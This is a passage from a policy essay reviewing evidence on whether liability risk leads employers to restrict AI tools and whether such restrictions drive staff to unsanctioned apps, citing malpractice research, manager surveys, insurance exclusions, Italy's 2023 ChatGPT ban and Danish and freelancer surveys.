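Greater malpractice liability risk has mostly not been linked to better patient outcomes. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of patient deaths found no evidence of a link with liability risk, and the other five found only limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. These findings count against the expectation that heavier liability would make hospitals supervise AI scribes well.

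An editorial in the same issue of JAMA, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), cautioned that the reviewers had pooled subtle changes in state law with very different measures, such as premiums and claims. Pooling them may have hidden real effects. One exception, cited in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, is Zabinski and Black (2022), which found that non-fatal safety incidents rose after caps on damages. This suggests that the threat of larger awards had prevented some incidents.

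The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the award. American courts used to judge doctors by local custom, and many states later switched to a national standard. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found evidence that doctors respond more to changes in the standard than to caps on damages. In the later version, as Courtemanche and Garuccio report it, higher standards reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but had no detectable effect elsewhere.

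The legal standard of care can also affect which kinds of doctors practise in a region. Frakes, Frank and Seabury, in *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply*, found that in regions that had done little surgery, surgeons' share of all doctors rose by a little over 2% when the law adopted national standards, which called for more surgery. For AI at work, these results favour telling employers what good supervision requires over simply increasing what they pay when something goes wrong.

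### Why doctors report more than researchers measure

In a Pennsylvania survey, 93% of specialists said they practised defensive medicine, while complete legal immunity cut military hospitals' inpatient spending by only 5%. Much of this gap arises because the first figure counts doctors and the second measures spending. A doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month counts towards the 93% as much as one who orders ten a day. The survey also asked about frequency, and Chan's commentary, *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, reports that 59% often ordered more tests than necessary.

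Doctors also make most decisions for several reasons. They may order a scan mainly to help the patient and partly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. A 2019 review also called *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of inpatient services was purely defensive and another 10.1% was partly defensive. If doctors count every decision in which they thought of a lawsuit, they will report far more defensive medicine than ending lawsuits would eliminate.

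The wording of a survey can add to the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reviewed 32 surveys of doctors for its 1994 report, *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*. OTA warned that doctors who are asked directly about defensive medicine may exaggerate it for political effect. Listing malpractice among the possible reasons can prompt them to choose it. But OTA also observed that without a list, doctors may answer as if they were sitting a medical exam and give only clinical reasons. Surveys also can't detect habits that doctors no longer notice.

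OTA therefore gave doctors hypothetical patients and asked what they would do and why. It didn't tell them the study was about malpractice, although the questionnaires listed malpractice as one of five possible reasons. OTA estimated that liability was the main cause of less than 8% of diagnostic procedures, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns against limits on lawsuits.

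Better questions can still produce large estimates. Relias Media's *1/3 of imaging costs defensive, study says* describes a study in which 72 orthopaedic surgeons recorded their reasons for each scan as they ordered it. They attributed about a third of the cost of imaging to defensive medicine. The surgeons had volunteered, so they may have cared more about the issue than most surgeons, but their figure isn't far from the 22% fall in diagnostic testing that Frakes and Gruber found. When doctors describe particular decisions about one kind of care, their reports may match the records more closely than the contrast between 93% and 5% suggests.

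Natural experiments can also understate the effect of liability. A study of damage caps compares doctors under higher and lower legal risk, so it misses any caution they show at both levels. OTA thought this baseline caution might be large, because doctors read about enormous verdicts elsewhere and may be almost as defensive when their own risk is small. The JAMA editorial similarly says that doctors' understanding of the law is incomplete and doesn't track their actual exposure. Frakes and Gruber's study comes closer to removing the baseline, but military doctors also treat dependants who can sue, and they may keep the same habits with all patients.

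Statewide records can also miss avoidance when one surgeon turns away a risky patient and another operates. The first surgeon can truthfully report avoidance even though the total number of operations has not changed.

All of this should make readers cautious about surveys in which managers say legal risk holds back AI. Suppose 100 firms each consider ten uses of AI, and 60 of them drop one use because of legal advice. A survey could accurately report that liability had led 60% of firms to restrict AI, even though firms had dropped only 6% of proposed uses. Managers may also find it easier to blame the law than to admit that a project had no budget, and firms that want weaker regulation have a reason to exaggerate.

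Surveys might also understate how often legal risk keeps companies from using AI. If a company never considers AI for a task because everyone assumes the lawyers would object, managers will have no decision to report. Researchers would get more reliable answers by describing a specific tool, asking managers whether they would approve it, and listing legal risk among several possible reasons, without revealing the study's purpose. To measure the effect of liability law, they would also need to compare similar firms under different rules.

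### How well doctors stand in for employers

Medical malpractice law is mostly based on negligence, so a doctor who fears being sued can order an extra scan and later use it to show that the care was reasonable. Jena and colleagues found that in six of seven specialties, doctors who spent more on their patients faced fewer claims. Among internal medicine doctors, the fifth who spent the least had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent the most. Doctors could easily conclude that the extra spending protected them, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

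Under strict liability, an extra scan would protect a doctor only if it prevented an injury, so studies of unnecessary tests are a poor guide to its effects. These studies may also understate how often doctors would refuse patients under strict liability, because doctors who can protect themselves with extra care have less need to turn patients away.

In practice, malpractice law separates careful from careless doctors less well than the textbook rule suggests. Kessler cites research from New York in which five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence, so to a careful doctor the system may look rather like strict liability. But only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation, which left most of the harm uncompensated. Strict liability that worked properly would make an employer pay for much more of the harm.

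Insurance is another difference. Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, and Kessler notes that premiums don't depend strongly on a doctor's own record. A lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation, which helps explain why doctors react to legal risk even though insurers pay most of the damages. A company doesn't feel that stress, though the compliance officer who approved the tool might. If insurers refused to cover AI, an employer would have to pay damages itself and could be more cautious than an insured doctor. Rural specialists in Matsa's study had more uninsured legal costs and reacted more strongly to caps, which is some evidence for this.

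Health insurance also pays for much of a doctor's caution, such as an extra scan, and the doctor may even earn a fee for it. Kessler thinks defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if others did not pay for it. An employer that hires a second reader pays the whole salary, so excessive checking should be less tempting, but refusing the AI tool may then seem a cheaper way to avoid risk.

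The evidence from medicine therefore gives good support to a modest version of step 2. Professionals change worthwhile decisions because of legal risk, even when they are insured, but the measured effects on total treatment are usually below 10%. They usually respond by providing extra care. Evidence that they refuse useful work is weaker and mostly concerns marginal cases, such as some caesareans and specialists in remote areas. Strict liability might produce more refusals than malpractice law does, but none of these studies tested that.

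The biggest difference is what happens after a refusal. When a surgeon turns away a risky patient, the patient may wait longer or travel further, but the next surgeon also has a licence, insurance and a duty of care. Doctors whose hospital refuses them an AI scribe may instead use a phone app that nobody at the hospital has checked. The same amount of avoidance could then do more damage than it does in defensive medicine, or less if the doctors go back to typing. Malpractice researchers studied doctors and patients, not staff whose employer had refused them a tool, so their work offers no evidence for step 3 and no estimate of the displacement share that step 4 depends on.

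## Whether legal risk makes organisations hold back AI

Most of the evidence about AI itself comes from surveys of managers. In the best study, researchers told some American managers about the law but not others, then asked all of them how much AI they planned to use.

### An experiment with managers

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues ran the experiment online in August 2019 and published it as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024). The detailed results used here come from the same team's earlier draft, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

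The final sample was 1,245 managers at businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport. All of them read a short text about the promise of AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency, with no mention of law. The other managers each read about one of four kinds of law:

- **Existing law:** careless use of AI could already make a firm liable under tort law (the law of compensation for harm), and using it to hire or dismiss people could bring claims under employment, labour and civil rights law.
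- **A general AI law:** the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and what effects the systems had.
- **Privacy law:** California's Consumer Privacy Act would soon regulate how firms used personal data.
- **Industry rules:** the federal regulator for the manager's own industry had begun to deal with AI in a particular way.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4.

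| What managers read about | Change in planned processes | As a share of the average | Change in strategy's share of the AI budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | −0.62 | −18% | +2.7 points |
| A general AI law | −0.55 | −16% | +3.0 points |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | +0.4 points (could easily be chance) |
| Industry rules | −0.39 (could be chance) | −11% | +2.2 points |

The result for existing law is the most useful because these managers were just as liable before they read the reminder. If 100 such managers had planned 340 uses of AI between them, the reminder would have removed about 62, or 18%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 32%. This suggests that many managers hadn't been thinking about the law, and that they planned to use AI less once they did.

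This result supports step 2 of the critics' claim only in part. The reminder described negligence and discrimination law together, so the result doesn't show which worried managers. No group read about strict liability. The experiment also can't show whether the 62 abandoned uses were worth having. A manager who dropped a hiring tool after being reminded that a biased one could lead to a lawsuit may have made a better decision.

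The effect also varied widely by industry and firm size. Retail managers planned 23% to 28% less AI in all four groups, while transport managers showed no clear reaction to any of the texts. In health care, the reminder of existing law cut planned use by about 15%, but that figure could be due to chance. The reductions were mainly at firms with revenue below $10 million, which fits Lyons's argument that legal risk weighs most on small organisations.

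### Less training, more strategy

Lee and colleagues also asked the managers to divide an AI budget among six kinds of spending. A firm that started with the average shares of a $100,000 budget and reacted like the managers reminded of existing law would raise its spending on AI strategy from $14,600 to $17,300. It would cut staff training from $16,400 to $14,400 and purchases of AI packages from $15,000 to $13,000. The evidence for the increase in strategy spending is stronger, because most of the cuts to training and purchases could individually be due to chance. None of the four texts clearly changed the total budget.

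This shift is small, but it is relevant to unsanctioned use because most employers provide a sanctioned tool by buying a package and training staff. If a hospital responds to legal worries by commissioning a strategy and postponing its AI scribe, its doctors have no approved scribe in the meantime. If it also cuts training, doctors who use a phone app will be worse at noticing when the app leaves an allergy out of a note.

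However, the experiment also gives some support to the view that liability improves supervision. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. Those who read the reminder of existing law also became more concerned about privacy and data security, and planned to hire more managers. Some of the strategy money might pay for rules and monitoring that make AI safer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra managers would supervise AI.

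Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* measured what managers intended to do, not what they did, as the researchers acknowledge. The managers spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and faced no consequences for saying they would use less AI. The effect of reading one paragraph may fade before the next budget meeting. It could also grow, since a company's lawyers can repeat the warning whenever someone proposes a new tool.

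A bigger limitation is that the experiment predates ChatGPT by three years. The managers were considering machine learning, image recognition and language processing, which firms generally had to buy or build. Few employees could have replaced such a system with an app on their phones. The managers therefore had little reason to ask whether staff would use AI anyway, which is now one of the main drawbacks of refusing it.

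### What firms say stops them

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses with at least ten employees why they don't use AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports that 53.6% of the businesses that answered in 2025 cited unclear legal consequences. More cited a lack of expertise (70.3%), while 52.7% cited data protection and 17.8% thought AI would not be useful.

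This question partly concerns liability. The Luxembourg version of the questionnaire, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), gives liability for damage caused by AI as its example of an unclear legal consequence.

But the question goes only to firms that have considered AI and don't use it, which are 11.1% of the total. Out of 1,000 EU firms, about 200 used AI in 2025, 690 had never considered it, and 110 had considered it but weren't using it. About 60 of those 110 cited legal uncertainty, so the same answers can be reported as 54% of the firms asked or 6% of all firms. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) reports slightly higher shares among bigger firms, with legal uncertainty a reason for 7.5% of all medium-sized firms and 8.1% of all large ones. Both groups cited expertise and data protection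 more often.

Firms could also choose as many reasons as they liked. A company with nobody who understands AI may well find the law unclear too, but it would still lack that expertise if the law were clearer.

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, surveyed 604 firms and found that 53% named legal uncertainty as one of the biggest obstacles to using AI. The share was also 53% among firms that already used AI. If legal uncertainty decided which firms adopted AI, we would expect firms without AI to cite this obstacle more often.

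Lack of know-how fits the pattern of a real barrier to adoption, because firms that don't use AI cite it more often than those that do. Only 34% of AI users cited it, compared with 53% of all firms, which implies roughly 63% among non-users. Legal worries could still limit firms after they start using AI. Bitkom's AI users had only two AI applications on average, and some may have discovered the legal problems only when they tried to do more.

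Austrian firms gave similar answers. In a survey of information and consulting companies by the research institute KMU Forschung Austria (2026), 39% named unclear legal consequences as a problem in using AI. However, the companies with no AI and no plans for it mostly gave other reasons: 52% saw no relevance or use for it in their business, and 30% had not yet looked into it.

Survey answers about legal risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), a survey of 4,686 firms by the German chambers of commerce, about 60% said legal uncertainty made it hard to use data, more than gave any other reason. When asked about digitalisation in general, firms most often named time and complexity as the difficulties. German firms may therefore worry about the law mainly where data is involved.

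### Adoption under different laws

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of EU firms using AI rose 6.5 percentage points to 20%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The AI Council at BCCI points out that part of that rise reflects a wider definition of AI. Over the same year, the share of hesitant firms citing legal uncertainty barely changed, from 52.5% to 53.6%.

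AI adoption has also grown quickly in Germany, even though many firms there complain about the law. Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) reports that 41% of German firms with at least 20 employees used AI in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Official figures in Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) put the share at 37% of firms with at least ten employees, and at 73% of large firms. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) warns that such estimates vary with the definition of AI, the wording of the question and the date. Both sets of German figures still show that many firms adopted AI despite their legal worries, but they can't show how many more would have done so under a milder law.

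Comparing countries doesn't help much either. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones. The AI Act covers both countries, so it can't explain that gap, but differences in wealth and skills could easily hide a moderate effect of law. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes Europe's lag behind the United States more to scarce capital and skills than to regulation.

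A better test would compare adoption before and after a legal change, both in places that changed the law and in places that did not. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker did this for electronic medical records in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2014). They found that American hospitals were a third less likely to adopt them after their states made electronic evidence easier to use in court.

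This is stronger evidence for step 2 than any survey, because it concerns what hospitals did. It also fits the earlier argument about why a liable hospital might not keep logs. However, Miller and Tucker studied rules of evidence, so their result doesn't show how hospitals would respond to a change from negligence to strict liability.

The EU's new product liability directive may make a similar study of AI possible, because member states are writing it into national law at different times. The directive places liability mainly on developers, so researchers would have to look for higher prices and missing features as well as employers that refuse AI.

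### Why employers banned chatbots

Samsung banned generative AI from company devices and internal networks in May 2023, after engineers had put source code into ChatGPT. It also told staff not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices. The company explained that data sent to these services ends up on outside servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it.

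Samsung was afraid of a leak, which would have harmed the company itself. If a competitor had obtained the code, Samsung would have lost a trade secret even if nobody had sued. Milder liability law would not have reduced that risk.

Verizon, an American telecoms company, blocked ChatGPT in February 2023. Its chief legal officer said it could lose control of customer information and source code. Fears of a leak and of legal trouble overlap here, but any fines and lawsuits would come mostly from privacy and data protection law.

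The way many bans ended also suggests that leaks were the main concern. In August 2023, OpenAI launched a business edition of ChatGPT and promised not to train its models on customers' business data. Banks had mostly lifted their bans by about 2025, although liability law had not become noticeably milder and the EU had adopted the AI Act. The business edition can still give wrong answers, so it would have given banks a good reason to lift their bans if they feared losing data, but little reason if they mainly feared lawsuits over wrong answers.

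Bitkom's survey suggests the same. Among all firms, 39% worried that company data would fall into the wrong hands, compared with 27% of those using AI, which implies about 46% of the rest. There was no such gap for legal uncertainty. *Many rules, few benefits*, from heise online, reports an undated Boston Consulting Group survey in which 62% of German companies were concerned about the data security of AI and just over half of German managers felt restricted by the law.

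Health care may be different. NHS England did warn of liability in its letter about AI scribes, and an error in a clinical note can injure a patient, unlike an error in a bank's presentation.

### What insurers exclude and what they require

An employer that can insure against AI claims has less reason to fear them, but some American insurers have begun to exclude AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

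Critics could fairly say that exclusions like these make employers more cautious, but a broad exclusion doesn't make it safer to refuse an approved tool and ignore what staff do next. Suppose the hospital's policy excludes all claims that involve AI. If the hospital refuses the scribe and an AI app on a doctor's phone leaves out the penicillin allergy, the insurer still won't pay. An exclusion that applied only to tools the employer supplied would be more harmful, because the hospital could then stay insured against the doctor's mistake by refusing the scribe.

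Exclusions can make careless employers less cautious. Suppose a small clinic's use of AI carries a 1% chance each year of a £3 million claim, so the expected harm is £30,000 a year. If the clinic has no insurance for AI and only £500,000 to lose, its own expected loss is £5,000 a year. An owner who looks only at that average may use AI too freely, while one who fears bankruptcy may refuse it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this inability to pay among the problems that insurance can help correct.

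Insurance can also make an employer careless, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. In an earlier example, a hospital spent £5,000 on training and saved £22,500 in liability. If an insurer covered all of that liability for a fixed premium, the hospital would save nothing by training its doctors. The insurer could restore the incentive by offering a £10,000 discount to hospitals that train staff, or by refusing to cover those that don't. Trout also lists monitoring, and refusing to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms.

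Some specialist insurers already work like this. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses the tools first, and insurers at Lloyd's of London back the cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. An employer that wants such cover has to show how it controls its AI, which encourages supervised use rather than avoidance.

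But insurers don't always improve safety. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing cover to win customers, and encouraging those customers to tick boxes or hide information. Trout expects insurers to make much less difference to small risks and product accidents than to catastrophes, partly because the market already gives firms some reason to be careful. The occasional faulty note from a scribe is closer to the small risks. It is unclear how many employers now have AI exclusions in their policies, or have given up a tool because of one.

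An insurer that wants to reduce the risk can test an approved AI scribe before covering it and require doctors to check its notes. It can't do either for a phone app that doctors use without the hospital's knowledge.

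## Whether restrictions drive staff to unsanctioned tools

When an employer refuses its staff an AI tool, some may use their own and others may do without. Researchers need to compare people who face a restriction with similar people who don't to find out how many do each. The best comparisons come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in 2023, and from a large survey of Danish workers in 2024. These comparisons are relevant only to step 3 of the critics' claim, because neither restriction came from a change in liability law.

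### Workarounds before chatbots

Employees were bypassing their IT departments long before ChatGPT. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company about why they broke its security rules. Many cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official rules and still do their jobs. They devised their own precautions, which the security staff usually couldn't see. Similarly, a doctor might dictate notes into a phone app but leave out the patient's name. The doctor may not realise that the rest of the note could identify the patient, and the hospital has no chance to point this out.

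Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, studied how employees justify breaking security rules. They borrowed the idea, from criminology, that people break rules they broadly accept by telling themselves this case is different. An employee might think that nobody will get hurt, that a deadline leaves no choice, or that years of good work have earned leeway. Employees who accepted such excuses were more likely to say they would break a security rule in an imagined situation. Once the researchers accounted for the excuses, the threat of formal sanctions had no clear effect.

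Results from other surveys conflict on sanctions. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that severe penalties discouraged misuse more than a high chance of detection did. Herath and Rao (2009) surveyed 312 employees and found that those who expected detection were more willing to comply, while those who expected severe punishment were less willing. Penalties probably deter some employees, but an employer can't rely on them to make a ban work.

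These surveys measured what employees said they would do and had no comparison group of employees without the rule. They mostly concerned rules that are a nuisance to follow, such as password rules. Breaking a ban on AI spares employees a nuisance and also gives them a useful tool, so they may be more tempted to break it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

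Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared how often the programmers published a "release", a packaged version of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 24 in every 1,000 published a release on a typical day. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian figure fell by about 12 per 1,000 relative to the other countries, or roughly half. Over the next three working days, there was no clear difference.

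This result is fragile. The true fall could plausibly have been less than a fifth or more than four-fifths. The ban had no clear effect on the programmers' total activity or on two broader measures of their output, and no clear effect on any of the four measures for users who listed no organisation. Only one of the eight comparisons for those two days therefore showed a clear effect. If the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

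*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced the earlier paper. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Its main results do not include the fall in releases. Overall, the ban had no clear effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, although they resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Programmers with newer accounts became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban. One explanation is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been wasting their time.

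A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks that included the entire ban. It estimated that the ban cut Italian programmers' output by 6.4%. Output fell by about 15% among the newest quarter of users, with no clear change among the rest.

Bonabi and colleagues disagree with Kreitmeir and Raschky about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners. The two teams define beginners differently, since Kreitmeir and Raschky include every account created from 2017 onwards, about half of their users. The length of the study doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar overall results from the first week of the ban alone.

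### Whether Italians got round the ban

By itself, the effect on output is little evidence for or against step 3. Output would barely have changed if every Italian programmer had found another way to reach ChatGPT within an hour, or if they had all stopped using it and it had never helped them much.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs that people were evading Italy's ban. Italian searches for tools that get round national blocks jumped on the first working day, then fell back over the next three. Use of one such tool was about 9% higher over the working week than they would have expected without the ban. They think searches fell because people soon found a way round it. The fall could also mean that many gave up, though the higher use of the tool suggests that some succeeded.

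These figures cover everyone in Italy who was online, including students and people using ChatGPT for fun. They also can't show what proportion of ChatGPT's users got round the ban, because a 9% rise in the use of one specialist tool could represent many of them or very few.

The loss of output doesn't show what proportion of programmers evaded the ban either, because nobody knows how much less programmers produce when they really go without ChatGPT. If they produce 8% less, and those who evaded the ban lost nothing, an average loss of 6.4% would mean that a fifth evaded it. If they produce 12.8% less, the same average would mean that half did.

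Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion barely affected their results. They reason that few people would have found a way round the ban in its first week, and their estimates for that week match those for the whole period. However, in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, searches were highest on the first working day, so the first week is a poor choice for a period without evasion.

Some programmers may have switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had yet launched in Europe, and they give later launch dates for both, which makes large-scale switching to those two unlikely. They also checked for switching to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. Output fell by about 5% in projects that used only programming languages Copilot fully supported, and by about 8.5%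 in projects that used only other languages. They see no meaningful difference. The gap could easily be due to chance, but some switching to Copilot would also produce a smaller drop in the projects it fully supported.

### Why an employer's ban is different

A national ban is harder to evade than an employer's. OpenAI blocked Italian users on their phones as well as their work computers, so they needed special software to regain access. A doctor whose hospital blocks a scribe app on its own network can open the same app on a phone using mobile data. This suggests more people would get round an employer's ban than got round Italy's.

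But the employee also has more to lose. The Italian authority's dispute was with OpenAI, so a programmer who found a way back to ChatGPT had little reason to fear punishment. An employee who breaks an employer's rule could lose their job. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers also forbid evasion tools on their devices and networks, and therefore expect that Italians mostly used such tools on private devices at home.

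The Italian ban also blocked ChatGPT for people whose employers allowed it, so a programmer who evaded the ban might still have been using a sanctioned tool. And GitHub's public projects include work by volunteers and hobbyists, which the researchers couldn't separate from paid work. Italy's experience therefore shows that people look for workarounds when a popular AI tool becomes unavailable, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the displacement share for employers.

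### Danish workers under different rules

In November and December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about their employers' chatbot rules for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They received about 25,000 complete responses from workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including teaching, accounting, law and software development. About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, another 21% said it allowed them to, and only 6% said it forbade them. The rest said there was no policy or didn't know of one.

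Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work, compared with 47% of other workers. The shares using one daily were 21% and 8%. These figures are adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience. Most workers in the 47% group had employers that allowed chatbots or had no clear policy, so that figure is not the rate of use under a ban.

Humlum and Vestergaard report that workers whose employers banned chatbots used them at roughly a third of the baseline rate. About 60% of all the workers had used a chatbot for work, which implies a rate of around 20% under a ban. If the baseline is instead the 47% for workers who weren't encouraged to use chatbots, the rate would be about 16%.

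The share of staff using chatbots ranged from more than four in five where employers encouraged their use to about one in five where employers forbade it. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic version of step 3, in which staff use chatbots at about the same rate whatever their employer's policy.

The survey compares different workplaces at one time, so some of the gap may have other causes. Danish bans were most persistent in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that demand factual accuracy, such as law. Comparing workers within the same occupation removes part of this problem. The age, size, productivity and ownership of firms explain only about 1% of the remaining variation in whether they encourage or forbid chatbots, which suggests that otherwise similar firms chose quite different rules. But a bank that bans chatbots may still give its advisers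 work for which chatbots are less useful, and those advisers might have used them less even without the ban.

The question also covered past use, so someone who tried ChatGPT for work in early 2023 and stopped when the employer banned it would still count as a user. The 20% figure therefore includes some people who were obeying the ban. But some workers who were breaking it may not have admitted this, even in a survey run through the national statistics office.

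Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports on an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, who saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT but were often held back by their employers' restrictions. This offers some support for the view that restrictions have a real effect, because people who could comfortably ignore a restriction would have had less reason to mention it.

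### Who carries on using chatbots

Many people may obey a ban because a chatbot doesn't save them much time. Among Danish users whose employers didn't encourage chatbots, the average saving was 2.2% of working hours, or 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. In the earlier example of a self-interested doctor, the expected penalty for using a banned app was £20 a week. If workers valued their time at £30 an hour, as that doctor did, the average user would gain £26, slightly more than the penalty, and might break the rule. A marketing professional, who saves 4.6%, would gain £55 and probably keep using the app, while a teacher, who saves 0.6%, would gain £7 and stop. If these figures are any guide, displacement should vary a lot between occupations.

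Men seem more willing than women to ignore a ban. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers prohibited chatbots, total use was far lower, but about 80% of the usual gender gap in use remained. They cite an experiment in which Norwegian students said what they would do in hypothetical situations. The gender gap arose largely because men said they would keep using ChatGPT when it was explicitly banned.

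Blind and low-vision programmers have an unusually strong reason to keep using AI despite a ban. In the interviews described earlier, five of the eight who worked under a total ban said they used AI secretly. Even if the eight had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The interviews are more useful for showing why people take the risk. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, one participant described choosing between secretly using AI to keep their job and working more slowly without it. Another explained that without AI they might have to press a series of keys to find a chat message while everyone else in the meeting waited.

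### Whether supplying a chatbot stops people using others

If people turn to unsanctioned tools because they have no approved one, supplying a good tool should reduce the use of outside products. At first sight, the Danish data suggest the opposite. Among workers whose employer had its own customised chatbot, 63% had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 59% where the employer provided a standard chatbot and 52% where it provided none. Weekly use followed the same pattern, at 36%, 30% and 24%.

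However, most of the customised chatbots were versions of ChatGPT. Employers typically took OpenAI's business product or connected to its models, then added data security and some internal information. A worker who used one might reasonably answer that they had used ChatGPT, and the survey can't separate that from use of a personal account. Employers that build chatbots may also have staff who were already more enthusiastic about AI, or may encourage AI of every kind.

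The figures therefore don't show that sanctioned tools fail to replace unsanctioned ones. To test that, researchers would need to ask people which account they used and whether their employer had approved it, then ask the same people again after the employer introduced its own chatbot.

Supplying a tool also isn't enough if some staff can't use it. One of the blind programmers worked for a company that had built its own version of ChatGPT, but it didn't work with the programmer's assistive technology, so in effect they had no approved tool.

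### Less use, but more of it hidden

A ban can reduce the total use of AI and still increase unsanctioned use. Suppose that 60 of a hospital's 100 doctors use an AI scribe, 50 of them with the approved product and 10 with their own apps. The hospital then bans all scribes, but 20 doctors use their own apps anyway. Total use has fallen by two-thirds, but unsanctioned use has doubled.

The hospital may also know less about the unsanctioned use that remains. Doctors who used their own apps when scribes were allowed might have mentioned it to a colleague or asked IT for help. Under a ban, telling anyone means admitting to misconduct. The blind programmers described taking care not to leave AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. One participant who sometimes managed other employees had "turned a blind eye" to secret use a few times, as long as people seemed to be using AI responsibly.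 Somebody in authority knew about that use, but the company as a whole still couldn't supervise it.

People also conceal things from employers that allow AI. One participant who benefited greatly from AI kept their project description vague for fear that too much detail would lead to new restrictions. The threat of restrictions can therefore leave an employer less informed even before it imposes them.

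Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found something similar among freelancers. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, they interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, along with 145 clients. The freelancers' most common approach was to disclose their use of AI only if the client asked. One took a client's silence about AI as a "silent 'yes'". Many assumed that the client already knew, and nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work. The clients were much less confident that they could.

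The researchers then showed real clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers and asked how they would respond. Freelancers were more willing to volunteer that they had used AI when the policy encouraged it. Clients, however, mostly wanted disclosure when their policy discouraged or prohibited AI, so those who wanted it were less likely to get it.

The freelancers also consistently misunderstood what the policies allowed, especially when a client permitted AI for some tasks and not others. For example, freelancers considered drafting emails a minor task, but clients considered it a major one if the email was going to customers. A freelancer could therefore break such a policy while believing they were following it. If staff do the same, some unsanctioned use under a partial ban comes from unclear rules, and an employer could reduce it by giving examples of what it allows.

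Freelancers' behaviour is only a rough guide to what staff would do. Freelancers depend on client ratings, work on their own equipment and often have no manager to ask, and they may find it easier than a hospital doctor to use AI unnoticed.

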